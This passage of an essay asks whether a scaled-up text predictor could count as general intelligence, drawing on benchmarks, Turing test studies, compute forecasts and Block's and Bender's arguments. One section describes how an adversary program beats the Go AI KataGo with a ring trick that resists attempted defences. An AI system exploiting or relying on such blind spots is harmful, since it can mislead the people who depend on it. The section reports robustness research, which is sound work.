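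Naam uses similar company data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the two sources count time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves METR's figures three or four times higher. METR's tasks are also unusually forgiving. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own description of its tasks as mostly "unpunishing", one of the differences it lists between them and real tasks. An agent can usually make a mistake and try again, which it couldn't do after sending a wrong payment.

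### Work judged by an employer's standard

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could replace its staff. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded the results by the standard they expect of one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

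Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

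An average of 82% with no passes shows how much the average-case criterion can differ from an employer's standard. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weren't the failures that nostalgebraist described. The last is a particular problem for the reply to LeCun, since a system can't repair errors that it mistakes for good work.

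METR found something similar that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff scored new tests of AI that the models had designed and found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement, and neither has a quick automatic check that reinforcement learning could use.

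Some benchmarks now measure consistency directly. On a test of financial analysis using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the errors independent, that would mean 91% accuracy on each attempt. The same article describes a stricter legal benchmark, probably about as strict as a client would be. One material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, however good the rest is.

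### Whether scale removes blunders

Marcus and Scott Alexander argued in 2022 about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes. Marcus had published a list of prompts that GPT-2 handled badly, and GPT-3 then handled many of them well. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected new failures from GPT-3. In one, the prompt described a thirsty person who had absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

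Alexander found that a later version of GPT-3 got many of these right too, and predicted that bigger models would stop making whatever blunders people found. Marcus replied that fixing particular examples, which the developers could have seen, doesn't fix the underlying weakness, so there would always be new blunders to find.

Alexander made his actual bet with a reader, wagering that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw several odd scenes, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. He claimed victory within months, withdrew the claim after readers objected to how he had judged the images, and won in 2025 with OpenAI's new image generator.

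Alexander was right about the blunders themselves. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, that the remaining gaps in AI were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. He called the new Claude "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. nostalgebraist's prediction that failures would stay just as senseless has held up poorly, at least for finished systems.

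It is less clear that scale caused the improvement. Developers added reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and tools between GPT-3 and the systems of 2026, and Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to the tools, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. No one has shown that a much larger base model would have stopped making GPT-3's blunders without these additions. Marcus's broader complaint about reliability also still applies in a milder form, since the failures in Epoch's test are subtler than the fatal grape juice but still make the work unusable as it stands.

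### Superhuman on average, beatable in the worst case

The clearest example of a system whose average and worst-case performance differ is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Human amateurs can beat the adversary.

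Its best method is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't react until the ring is beyond saving. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help.

The weakness was difficult to remove. In a 2024 study, members of the same group tested three defences, including repeated rounds of training against the attack and a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

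KataGo learned by reinforcement learning, with a clear winner in every game and plenty of practice. So whole-task rewards, though they help a lot with decisive tokens, don't guarantee good play in positions that seldom arise in training. KataGo's average results are barely affected, because ordinary opponents never play this way. KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a blind spot that an amateur could exploit. It isn't a language model, though, and nobody has shown that GPT-N would have a weakness this simple.

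### Which failures should disqualify a machine

People also make rare, strange mistakes. Surgeons leave sponges inside patients, and experienced drivers take the wrong exit on the way home. A good magician can fool nearly everyone in a theatre with one movement, much as the adversary fools KataGo. If AGI required uniform reliability, no person would have general intelligence either. Chen and colleagues likewise argued that a machine need not be perfect.

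It is also no longer obvious that people do much better than models as tasks get longer. METR's human testers fail at long tasks too, although Ord noted in 2025 that their success fell off more slowly than his model predicts. A commenter on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* says models had basically caught up with the testers on this measure by Claude 4.5. The estimates are noisy, and the commenter thinks testers with better incentives would have set a higher standard.

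One real difference is that people's errors vary from person to person. If 1,000 clerks each misread one invoice in 1,000, their mistakes fall on different invoices and a colleague can usually catch them. If 1,000 copies of one model handle the invoices, they will probably all misread the same wording, including the copy that checks the work. This is a strong reason to be careful about giving GPT-N control of a payment system, but a poor reason to deny that it is intelligent, since a person wouldn't become less intelligent if 999 exact copies of them existed.

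A better test is whether a failure shows that an ability is missing, and repeating the task helps to find out. If a system fails once in 20 attempts at the same problem, it has the ability but sometimes lapses. If it fails the first ten attempts and succeeds after someone rewords the question, it has the ability but can't be relied on to use it, as janus found with GPT-3's sorting. If it fails every time, however the question is worded, it probably lacks the ability. If this happens across a whole class of tasks that most educated adults can do, the system has a gap in its generality, and a high average on other tasks doesn't make up for it.

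By this test, a GPT-N that occasionally sent a wrong payment could still be AGI. One that could do every step of a year's project but never finish the whole project would lack an ability that people have mainly because they notice and fix their mistakes. That inability would rule GPT-N out under OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomous work, but perhaps not under the definition of Chen and colleagues, who would accept an oracle that only answers questions.

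Failures that an opponent has to search for are the hardest to judge. Falling for a trick once seems compatible with general intelligence, since people do it too. But a Go professional who lost a game to the ring trick would watch for it next time, whereas KataGo keeps losing to it until someone retrains it. A language model with fixed weights would also repeat its mistake in every new conversation unless someone gave it a note about the last one.

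## Whether being indistinguishable from a human writer is enough

We could judge a machine by whether anyone can tell its work from a person's, instead of deciding which failures should disqualify it. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this in 1950. He argued that a judge who couldn't tell a person and a machine apart would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The idea suits GPT-N because a model that predicts human text better usually also writes text that is harder to distinguish from people's.

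In Turing's imitation game, the person and the machine both try to pass for human. Turing adapted it from a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. People often add a pass mark based on his guess, elsewhere in the article, that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, separate from the test.

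### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

In the first large tests of language models, each judge talked to only one hidden partner. In a 2023 online game with two-minute chats, more than 1.5 million players guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of five-minute conversations and took real people for people in 67%.

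Turing's version is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of them is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each played four rounds as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted with both players side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages.

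Every language model was prompted to convince the judge that it was human. Some also had a persona prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

| System | Persona prompt | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
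| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't all guessing, and GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did significantly better than the real people it played against. By the time of a follow-up with 15-minute games, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges in that study chose GPT-5 in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

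These results are impressive as imitation but are much weaker evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it, using the same weights. The prompt changed how the model wrote without adding to what it had learned in training.

A 73% win rate isn't quite indistinguishability either, because someone who knew about the result could do well against this system by choosing whichever player seemed *less* human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that the human players might have done as well if they had also played a slangy 19-year-old. That seems fair, but it makes the game look more like a contest in meeting judges' expectations.

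The judges rarely tested the players' reasoning. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Judges were unusually accurate when they chose a player as the human for not knowing something, so a machine may have to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

Jones and Bergen suggest testing for hours instead of minutes, recruiting experts, paying judges for accuracy and letting them practise. Even with these changes, a conversation would be weak evidence that a system could complete a year-long project. Their test used finished systems, so it doesn't show how a base model would do.

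### Matching texts and inattentive judges

A judge may fail to tell a machine's text from a human's because the two really match, or because they differ in ways the judge doesn't notice. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. People and OpenAI models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges, including more than 3,800 people, then saw a human answer and a machine answer about the same story and tried to tell which was which.

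People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer over GPT-5's. But a simple statistical classifier using features such as length, punctuation and typos was correct about 92.5% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also much more accurate than people.

Something similar was true of the imitation game. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human judges had correctly judged 55% of these pairs, and only 40% of those in which the machine had a persona prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly judged 78% of all the pairs, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, 89%. These automatic judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training, but their results show that the transcripts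 contained evidence that people had missed.

That evidence may have little to do with intelligence. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, although ELIZA's replies are so clumsy that Claude identified it every time. The detector seems to recognise statistical traces of language models, and an excellent scientist could also leave such traces, for example by using unusual punctuation.

Whether a model passes a Turing test also depends on what the judges believe machines can do. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading language model passed a Turing test in Finland, partly because it could do things the judges didn't think a model could do. The same transcript might not fool them a year later, if they had learned by then that models could do these things.

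### How quickly an ideal judge could decide

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) turn the imitation game into a method for forecasting AI, which they call the Direct Approach. It assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a machine's programs had more bugs than an expert's, a skilled judge could tell the two apart by the bugs. So if no judge can tell them apart, the machine must be at least as good as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu then use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power training such a machine would take.

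In their version of the game, the judge asks no questions and reads a single text, one token at a time. An ideal judge knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. She starts with even odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities at every token. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Probability for a person | Probability for the model | Ratio | Odds that the model wrote it |
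|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| soup | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1/2 | 3 to 1 |
| delights | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 | 12 to 1 |

If she stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way, she now decides that the model wrote the text. She will be wrong about once in 11 such decisions.

Adding the logarithms of these ratios is easier than multiplying the ratios. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 10, or about 2.3. The number of tokens she needs depends on how much evidence each token adds on average, which is related to the loss.

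Loss is an average of negative log probabilities. On human text, the gap between the model's loss, L, and the irreducible loss, E, is therefore the average log of the ratio of the person's probability for each token to the model's. This gap is the average evidence per token that a person wrote the text rather than the model.

When the model wrote the text, the judge needs the average evidence that it is machine-made. This is a slightly different quantity, because the average is over the model's text instead of people's. The two are close if the model nearly matches people, and Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, treats them as equal. The average number of tokens before an ideal judge decides is then roughly

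T ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

Liu applied this to GPT-4, using an outside estimate that training took 2 × 10^25 operations. The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues puts a model trained with that much compute about 0.14 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about 2.3/0.14, or 16 tokens. The evidence would fluctuate within a particular text, so the judge might need many more or fewer.

### Slower judges

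No real judge knows all these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples that a particular judge needs to reliably tell its work from a human expert's. A sample is a token in text and could be a move in chess. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a program's play from a human expert's, the program would probably be about as good as a grandmaster, since very few games last that long.

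They model a human judge as an ideal judge who gathers evidence more slowly by a constant factor, called the slowdown factor. A judge who notices only a tenth of the evidence has a slowdown factor of 10 and would need about 160 tokens to identify GPT-4.

Nobody has measured the slowdown factor well. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, polled its own staff and settled on a median of 53, with a 70% chance that the true value lies between about 10 and 290. Liu made a rough estimate from the 2023 online game. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which works out at 0.01 to 0.03 of evidence per token. Dividing GPT-4's 0.14 by those figures gives a factor of about 5 to 14. But the game used several models, and only GPT-4 had a good public estimate of its training compute.

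Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a direct experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers would then compare the number of words they needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Liu objected that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's evidence for a phrase that never appears in the human texts, and suggested using texts from two language models instead, so that both probabilities are known exactly. However, people's slowdown factor for telling two models apart might differ from their slowdown factor for telling a model from a person.

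### The price of a convincing paper

Under the 2022 scaling formula, doubling the length of text a model can write before a judge identifies it takes about 90 times as much compute, because it requires halving the gap between the model's loss and the formula's minimum loss.

Suppose GPT-N has to write a 10,000-token scientific paper that a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would only just identify as machine-written by the end. Its gap can be no more than 10 × 2.3/10,000, or 0.0023. GPT-4's gap is about 60 times larger, and reducing it to 0.0023 would take roughly 3 × 10^11 times GPT-4's compute, or 6 × 10^36 operations.

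Liu's own example was a 4,000-word paper, a little under 5,000 tokens, which would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's training compute. Assuming GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, Liu put the price at $20 quadrillion, or 200 years of the world's economic output. At the same cost per operation, the 10,000-token paper would take about 30,000 years of output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, by which Liu meant a transformer trained only to predict lightly filtered text.

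The result depends greatly on the slowdown factor, as the table shows for a 10,000-token paper. The last column gives the odds an ideal judge would have reached by the point where the slower judge reached 10 to 1.

| Slowdown factor | Tokens needed to identify GPT-4 | Training compute for the paper | Ideal judge's odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 × 10^43 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 160 | 6 × 10^36 | 10^10 to 1 |
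| 53 | 870 | 1 × 10^32 | 10^53 to 1 |
| 290 | 4,800 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^290 to 1 |

With a factor of 290, the required compute is about 20 times the 10^26 operations that Kaplan gave as a ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models. With a factor of 10, it is 60 billion times that ceiling. Both factors are within the range that Epoch's staff thought plausible.

Liu also held the training method fixed, whereas developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed about threefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 12-fold a year. At that rate, the length of text a model could write before detection would double about every 1.8 years. Even with a slowdown factor of 10, GPT-4's successors would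 reach the 10,000-token paper about 11 years after GPT-4, or about 24 years after it if only the algorithms improved.

Those trends may not last. If Kaplan's ceiling is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than five times GPT-4's compute, far less than fourfold annual growth would have produced. Much of the recent improvement has also come from choosing better training text, which can raise test scores without making a model match ordinary human writing more closely. A model built with much better algorithms might no longer be a scaled-up GPT in Liu's sense, since Liu listed better architecture and higher-quality data among what AGI might need. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the 200-year figure much more than it weakens Liu's conclusion as worded.

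Epoch's interactive forecast used the same framework but gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. It used a higher slowdown factor than Liu and included progress in algorithms, hardware and spending. It also lowered the compute requirement, for example from 10^32 operations to 10^30, because the method gives an upper limit. Epoch said the result did not represent its authors' overall views.

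### Why the estimate is only an upper limit

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere liked Epoch's approach and recommended publishing it. But he wanted it to be clearer that the approach gives an upper limit on the compute needed for transformative AI, and only if the scaling laws continue to hold and the other assumptions don't introduce much error.

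It is an upper limit because a machine can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a Go program that plays extremely well but makes moves no person would make. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a proof, even though nobody would mistake it for the unaided work of one mathematician. Punctuation helped Zhao and colleagues' classifier identify GPT-5. Much of a model's training compute could go into copying people's commas and typos without making the model any better at research.

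This undermines Liu's argument. Even if meeting this one sufficient standard would cost 200 years of world output, AGI might cost less, because a scaled-up GPT might become generally intelligent long before it could pass as a human author. Liu's forecast has held up better than the argument for it. The most capable systems of 2026 added a great deal to text prediction, but a larger base model might not have needed those additions.

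### Whether indistinguishability is sufficient

For an ideal judge, the principle that indistinguishability implies competence is close to a theorem. Suppose a mathematics paper is equally likely to come from the machine or from an expert, and no judge, however skilled, could tell which more than 55% of the time. Then the share of correct papers can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the machine and the experts, because if the difference were bigger, a judge could beat 55% just by checking the proofs. If 90% of the experts' papers are correct, at least 80% of the machine's must be.

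The Direct Approach sets a weaker standard, because when a model's k-performance equals the length of a paper, the judge can usually identify the model by the end. The standard is even weaker with slower judges. With a slowdown factor of 10, a paper just long enough for a human judge to identify the model contains enough evidence for an ideal judge to reach odds of 10 billion to 1. All of that evidence might come from harmless habits of style, or some of it might come from reasoning mistakes that the human judge overlooked. A high slowdown factor lowers the forecast of how much compute is needed, but it also makes the judge's failure a less reliable sign of competence.

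A single token, such as a minus sign in a derivation, can decide whether a paper is correct. If experts get that sign right 99% of the time and the model only half the time, a wrong sign is 50 times as likely in a paper by the model as in one by an expert. Only a judge who checks the derivation can use this evidence. A judge who reads only for style may pass a model whose papers are wrong half the time.

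Sempere had a different objection to the slowdown factor: if people were only slower by a constant, they could notice this and correct for it by updating faster. He suspected that they also make errors, sometimes counting evidence for the wrong side. Barnett and Besiroglu's alternative description partly answers the first point, since a judge who never notices most of the evidence can't correct for it.

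Jones and Bergen's results support Sempere on the error rate. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right only 27% of the time, whereas an ideal judge slowed down by any constant would still do better than chance. These judges drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence they gathered, perhaps because they took slang and a casual manner as signs of a person.

People also don't clearly become more accurate with longer texts, although the slowdown model predicts that they should. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real online discussions from generated ones, found no significant effect of length either. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy even for automatic judges. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, however, longer games were associated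 with better accuracy against Llama. All these texts were short compared with a scientific paper, so length could matter more over 10,000 tokens.

Sempere also worried about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally give themselves away. Suppose a model matches people exactly, except that on average once every 1,000 tokens it writes something no person would, such as a sudden film review in an encyclopedia article. This adds only about 0.001 to its loss. The formula predicts that an ideal judge would need 2,300 tokens to identify the model, and that a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need 23,000. But anyone would spot the film review, so both judges would need about 1,000 tokens. The slowdown factor therefore isn't constant, because people notice some differences immediately and never notice others.

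### Problems with the statistics

The calculation also depends on evidence building up at a steady rate. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, which roughly means that the statistics of a text don't change as it goes on and that one long enough sample represents the whole. They acknowledge that real language isn't like this but think the approximation may be useful. Sempere mostly accepted the approximation, though he wondered whether it covers texts that report new discoveries.

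In a long document, a model might also become distinguishable from a human writer well before the formula predicts. It may match people closely over the few thousand tokens in its context window and then contradict page 2 on page 20. Evidence that a model wrote the text would then build up faster late in the document than its average loss suggests.

The uncertainty about the floor is a more basic problem, because the 10,000-token paper requires a gap of at most 0.0023. Suppose transformers do approach a loss of 1.69, as the formula predicts, but a perfect predictor would reach 1.685. The gap could then never fall below 0.005, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would identify even an infinitely large model after about 4,600 tokens.

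When a commenter raised this problem, Barnett agreed that a larger model might never reach the true floor, partly because of its limited context window. He thought this wasn't a problem in principle for a broad enough class of models, and said his main aim was to improve on forecasts that compare AI with the human brain. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a research idea, but it doesn't make the compute estimates more reliable.

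### Whose writing the model has to match

When a judge mistakes a model for a human, how much that shows about the model depends on the kind of person the judge took it for. Some judges took GPT-4.5 for an introverted 19-year-old, and their mistake showed that it could make small talk like one. If geometers had questioned it at length and taken it for a geometry professor, that would have been much better evidence of general intelligence.

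Barnett and Besiroglu compare the model with a human expert, but the loss in their formula comes from models trained on general text. Commenters objected that a model's loss on web pages may be a poor guide to how well it matches scientific papers. Further training on web pages could keep lowering the average loss without improving the model's scientific writing. Barnett agreed that the method needed scaling data from more relevant text. Even a model that matched published papers perfectly would sometimes write careless ones, because some published papers are careless.

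Another commenter argued that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model could match the existing literature and still only rehash it. Barnett replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems. In 2026, systems built on language models produced new results in mathematics, which supports him on this point, though they didn't do it by matching human papers more and more closely.

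His reply works less well for experimental science, where even a perfect predictor would have to invent its measurements. No judge could tell from the text alone that nobody had run the experiment. A judge who repeated the experiment might find out. But the training loss compares text only with other text, so inventing all the data would not raise it.

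## Whether it matters how the behaviour is produced

Suppose GPT-N wrote so much like an expert that no judge could tell the difference. Some philosophers would still doubt that it was intelligent, because they think intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A more practical worry is that a system that gets right answers by a poor method may fail on unfamiliar problems.

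### A machine that looks up every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without thinking. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that matches all three sentences so far and types its fourth. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write them all as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

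Block's argument runs as follows:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types during the hour.
2. The machine isn't intelligent, because it only finds its place in a list.
3. So the ability to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence.
4. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing behind it.

In support of step 2, Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of the person's own ability. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would deserve the credit for its own puns, even though people had built it.

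Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but have very different mental processes, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only some kinds of processing, such as searching a list.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. One obvious flaw is that it can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block had anticipated this objection and replied that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent. The same reply would apply to a language model with fixed weights, at least against the complaint that it doesn't know the news.

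### How long a table could keep talking

Block estimated that an hour's test would require about 10^1500 stored conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of entries at 10^400 even for 100-word conversations drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

Most of those strings of words are gibberish, so this count may overstate what the machine would need to store. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber counted only likely conversations. He used Shannon's estimate that English carries about 1 bit per character, or 5 bits per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 32. He then estimated that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits. The table applies the same arithmetic to other storage capacities, allowing just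 one bit for each conversation.

| Store | Capacity in bits | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's parameters, at 16 bits each | 3 × 10^12 | 8 words |
| The GPT-6 that the 2020 numbering implied | 3 × 10^18 | 12 words |
| A ball of dense memory two miles across | 2 × 10^28 | 19 words |
| The universe | 10^200 | 130 words |
| The universe, if Shieber was 1,000 orders of magnitude too low | 10^1200 | 800 words |

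At a normal speaking rate, even 800 words take only about four minutes. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further by counting the time signals need to cross the machine's memory. A universe-sized machine would take billions of years to fetch some of its answers. He calculated that no memorising machine of any size could last more than about 27 seconds in a Turing test.

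A real test contains only one conversation, which would be easy to store if the programmers knew it in advance. Shieber's argument must therefore also show that a machine that can answer the judge's questions could have answered others. He treats the test as a random sample of possible conversations. If a machine can handle only half of them, its chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random is below 1 in 500, and its chance of handling more than 750 out of 1,000 is below 1 in 10^27. A machine that keeps passing can almost certainly handle most of the conversations it was never given, and no physical table could hold that many.

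Block replied that he was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to converse sensibly. Because that is a claim about what a word means, a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it. Posting on a forum as NedBlock (2010), he wrote that of course the machine is impossible, and compared its intelligence to a jukebox's. He also pointed out that anyone who adds "without an enormous table" to the definition of intelligence has accepted his conclusion, because that is a condition on how the system works.

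Shieber concedes the logical point and says he has shown only that this objection to the Turing test fails in practice. The two positions are compatible. Good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence by definition, but in our universe it is excellent evidence that the speaker isn't using Block's table.

### Whether GPT-N escapes the argument

GPT-3 had room for a table of complete conversations only up to eight words long, so it was already doing something other than looking them up. A model a million times larger would have room for only four more words. GPT-N could still resemble Block's machine in a weaker way, by storing much of its training text and adapting the closest passage. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating this as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence rules it out. They note that neural networks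 can memorise random labels for millions of examples, where there is no pattern to learn. Models can also reproduce long passages of newspaper articles word for word.

But a language model can't memorise all of its training text. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about half a bit of storage per token. A model that predicts text as well as Chinchilla could compress it to about 2.8 bits per token. At that rate, Llama 2 could hold at most a fifth of its training text, and only if it stored nothing else. To predict the rest, it has to use patterns that cover many cases.

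This need to compress means that Block's example doesn't apply to GPT-N, but it doesn't show that GPT-N is intelligent. An ordinary file compressor also exploits patterns, and nobody thinks it understands the file. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was. Without a fuller account of it, we can't use his argument to decide whether a large neural network is intelligent.

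Block's remarks about credit are more useful here. No earlier author had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the computer-checked proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 can't be an echo of one in the way the machine's pun echoes a programmer's. But Claude relied on far more than text prediction, so the proof is better evidence that today's finished systems do more than echo people than that the plain GPT-N would.

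Block also suggested that a robot that worked out your replies by simulating your psychology might not be thinking. If so, a perfect predictor of human text might not be thinking either, since it may have to do something similar, and the same doubt would apply even to Aaronson's simulated Einstein. But Shieber reports that Block later said he had gone too far with this suggestion.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

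The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model fails to understand for a different reason: it learns only from the form of language, the marks or sounds themselves. They define meaning as the relation between this form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on form has no way to learn this relation.

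"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

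The octopus, posing as B, manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has noticed that B often replies "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so it sends that and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

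In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean.

Block's machine passes every test of the planned length, but Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail a sufficiently sensitive one. That prediction doesn't follow from their definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that a claim about meaning doesn't by itself imply anything about how well a model will do at tasks carried out entirely in language. Advising someone on how to fend off a bear with sticks is such a task, and today's chatbots do it competently. If they don't grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, they evidently don't need to for this task.

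The octopus also had very little to read. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what would happen if it had instead tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years. It would have seen many descriptions of coconuts, ropes and bear attacks. It still couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects just from having learned the word, but it could say how heavy one is and how to open it.

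Some evidence suggests that text contains more about how words connect to objects than the octopus story implies. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and vision models do the same for images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word embeddings onto image embeddings well enough to find the right visual concept from text. This is possible if text and images place things in similar relations, with lemons near limes and far from lorries. But someone still has to supply the images, which the octopus on its own would not have.

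Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turned the dispute into mathematics. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context that the speaker and listener share. The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once you know the words is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

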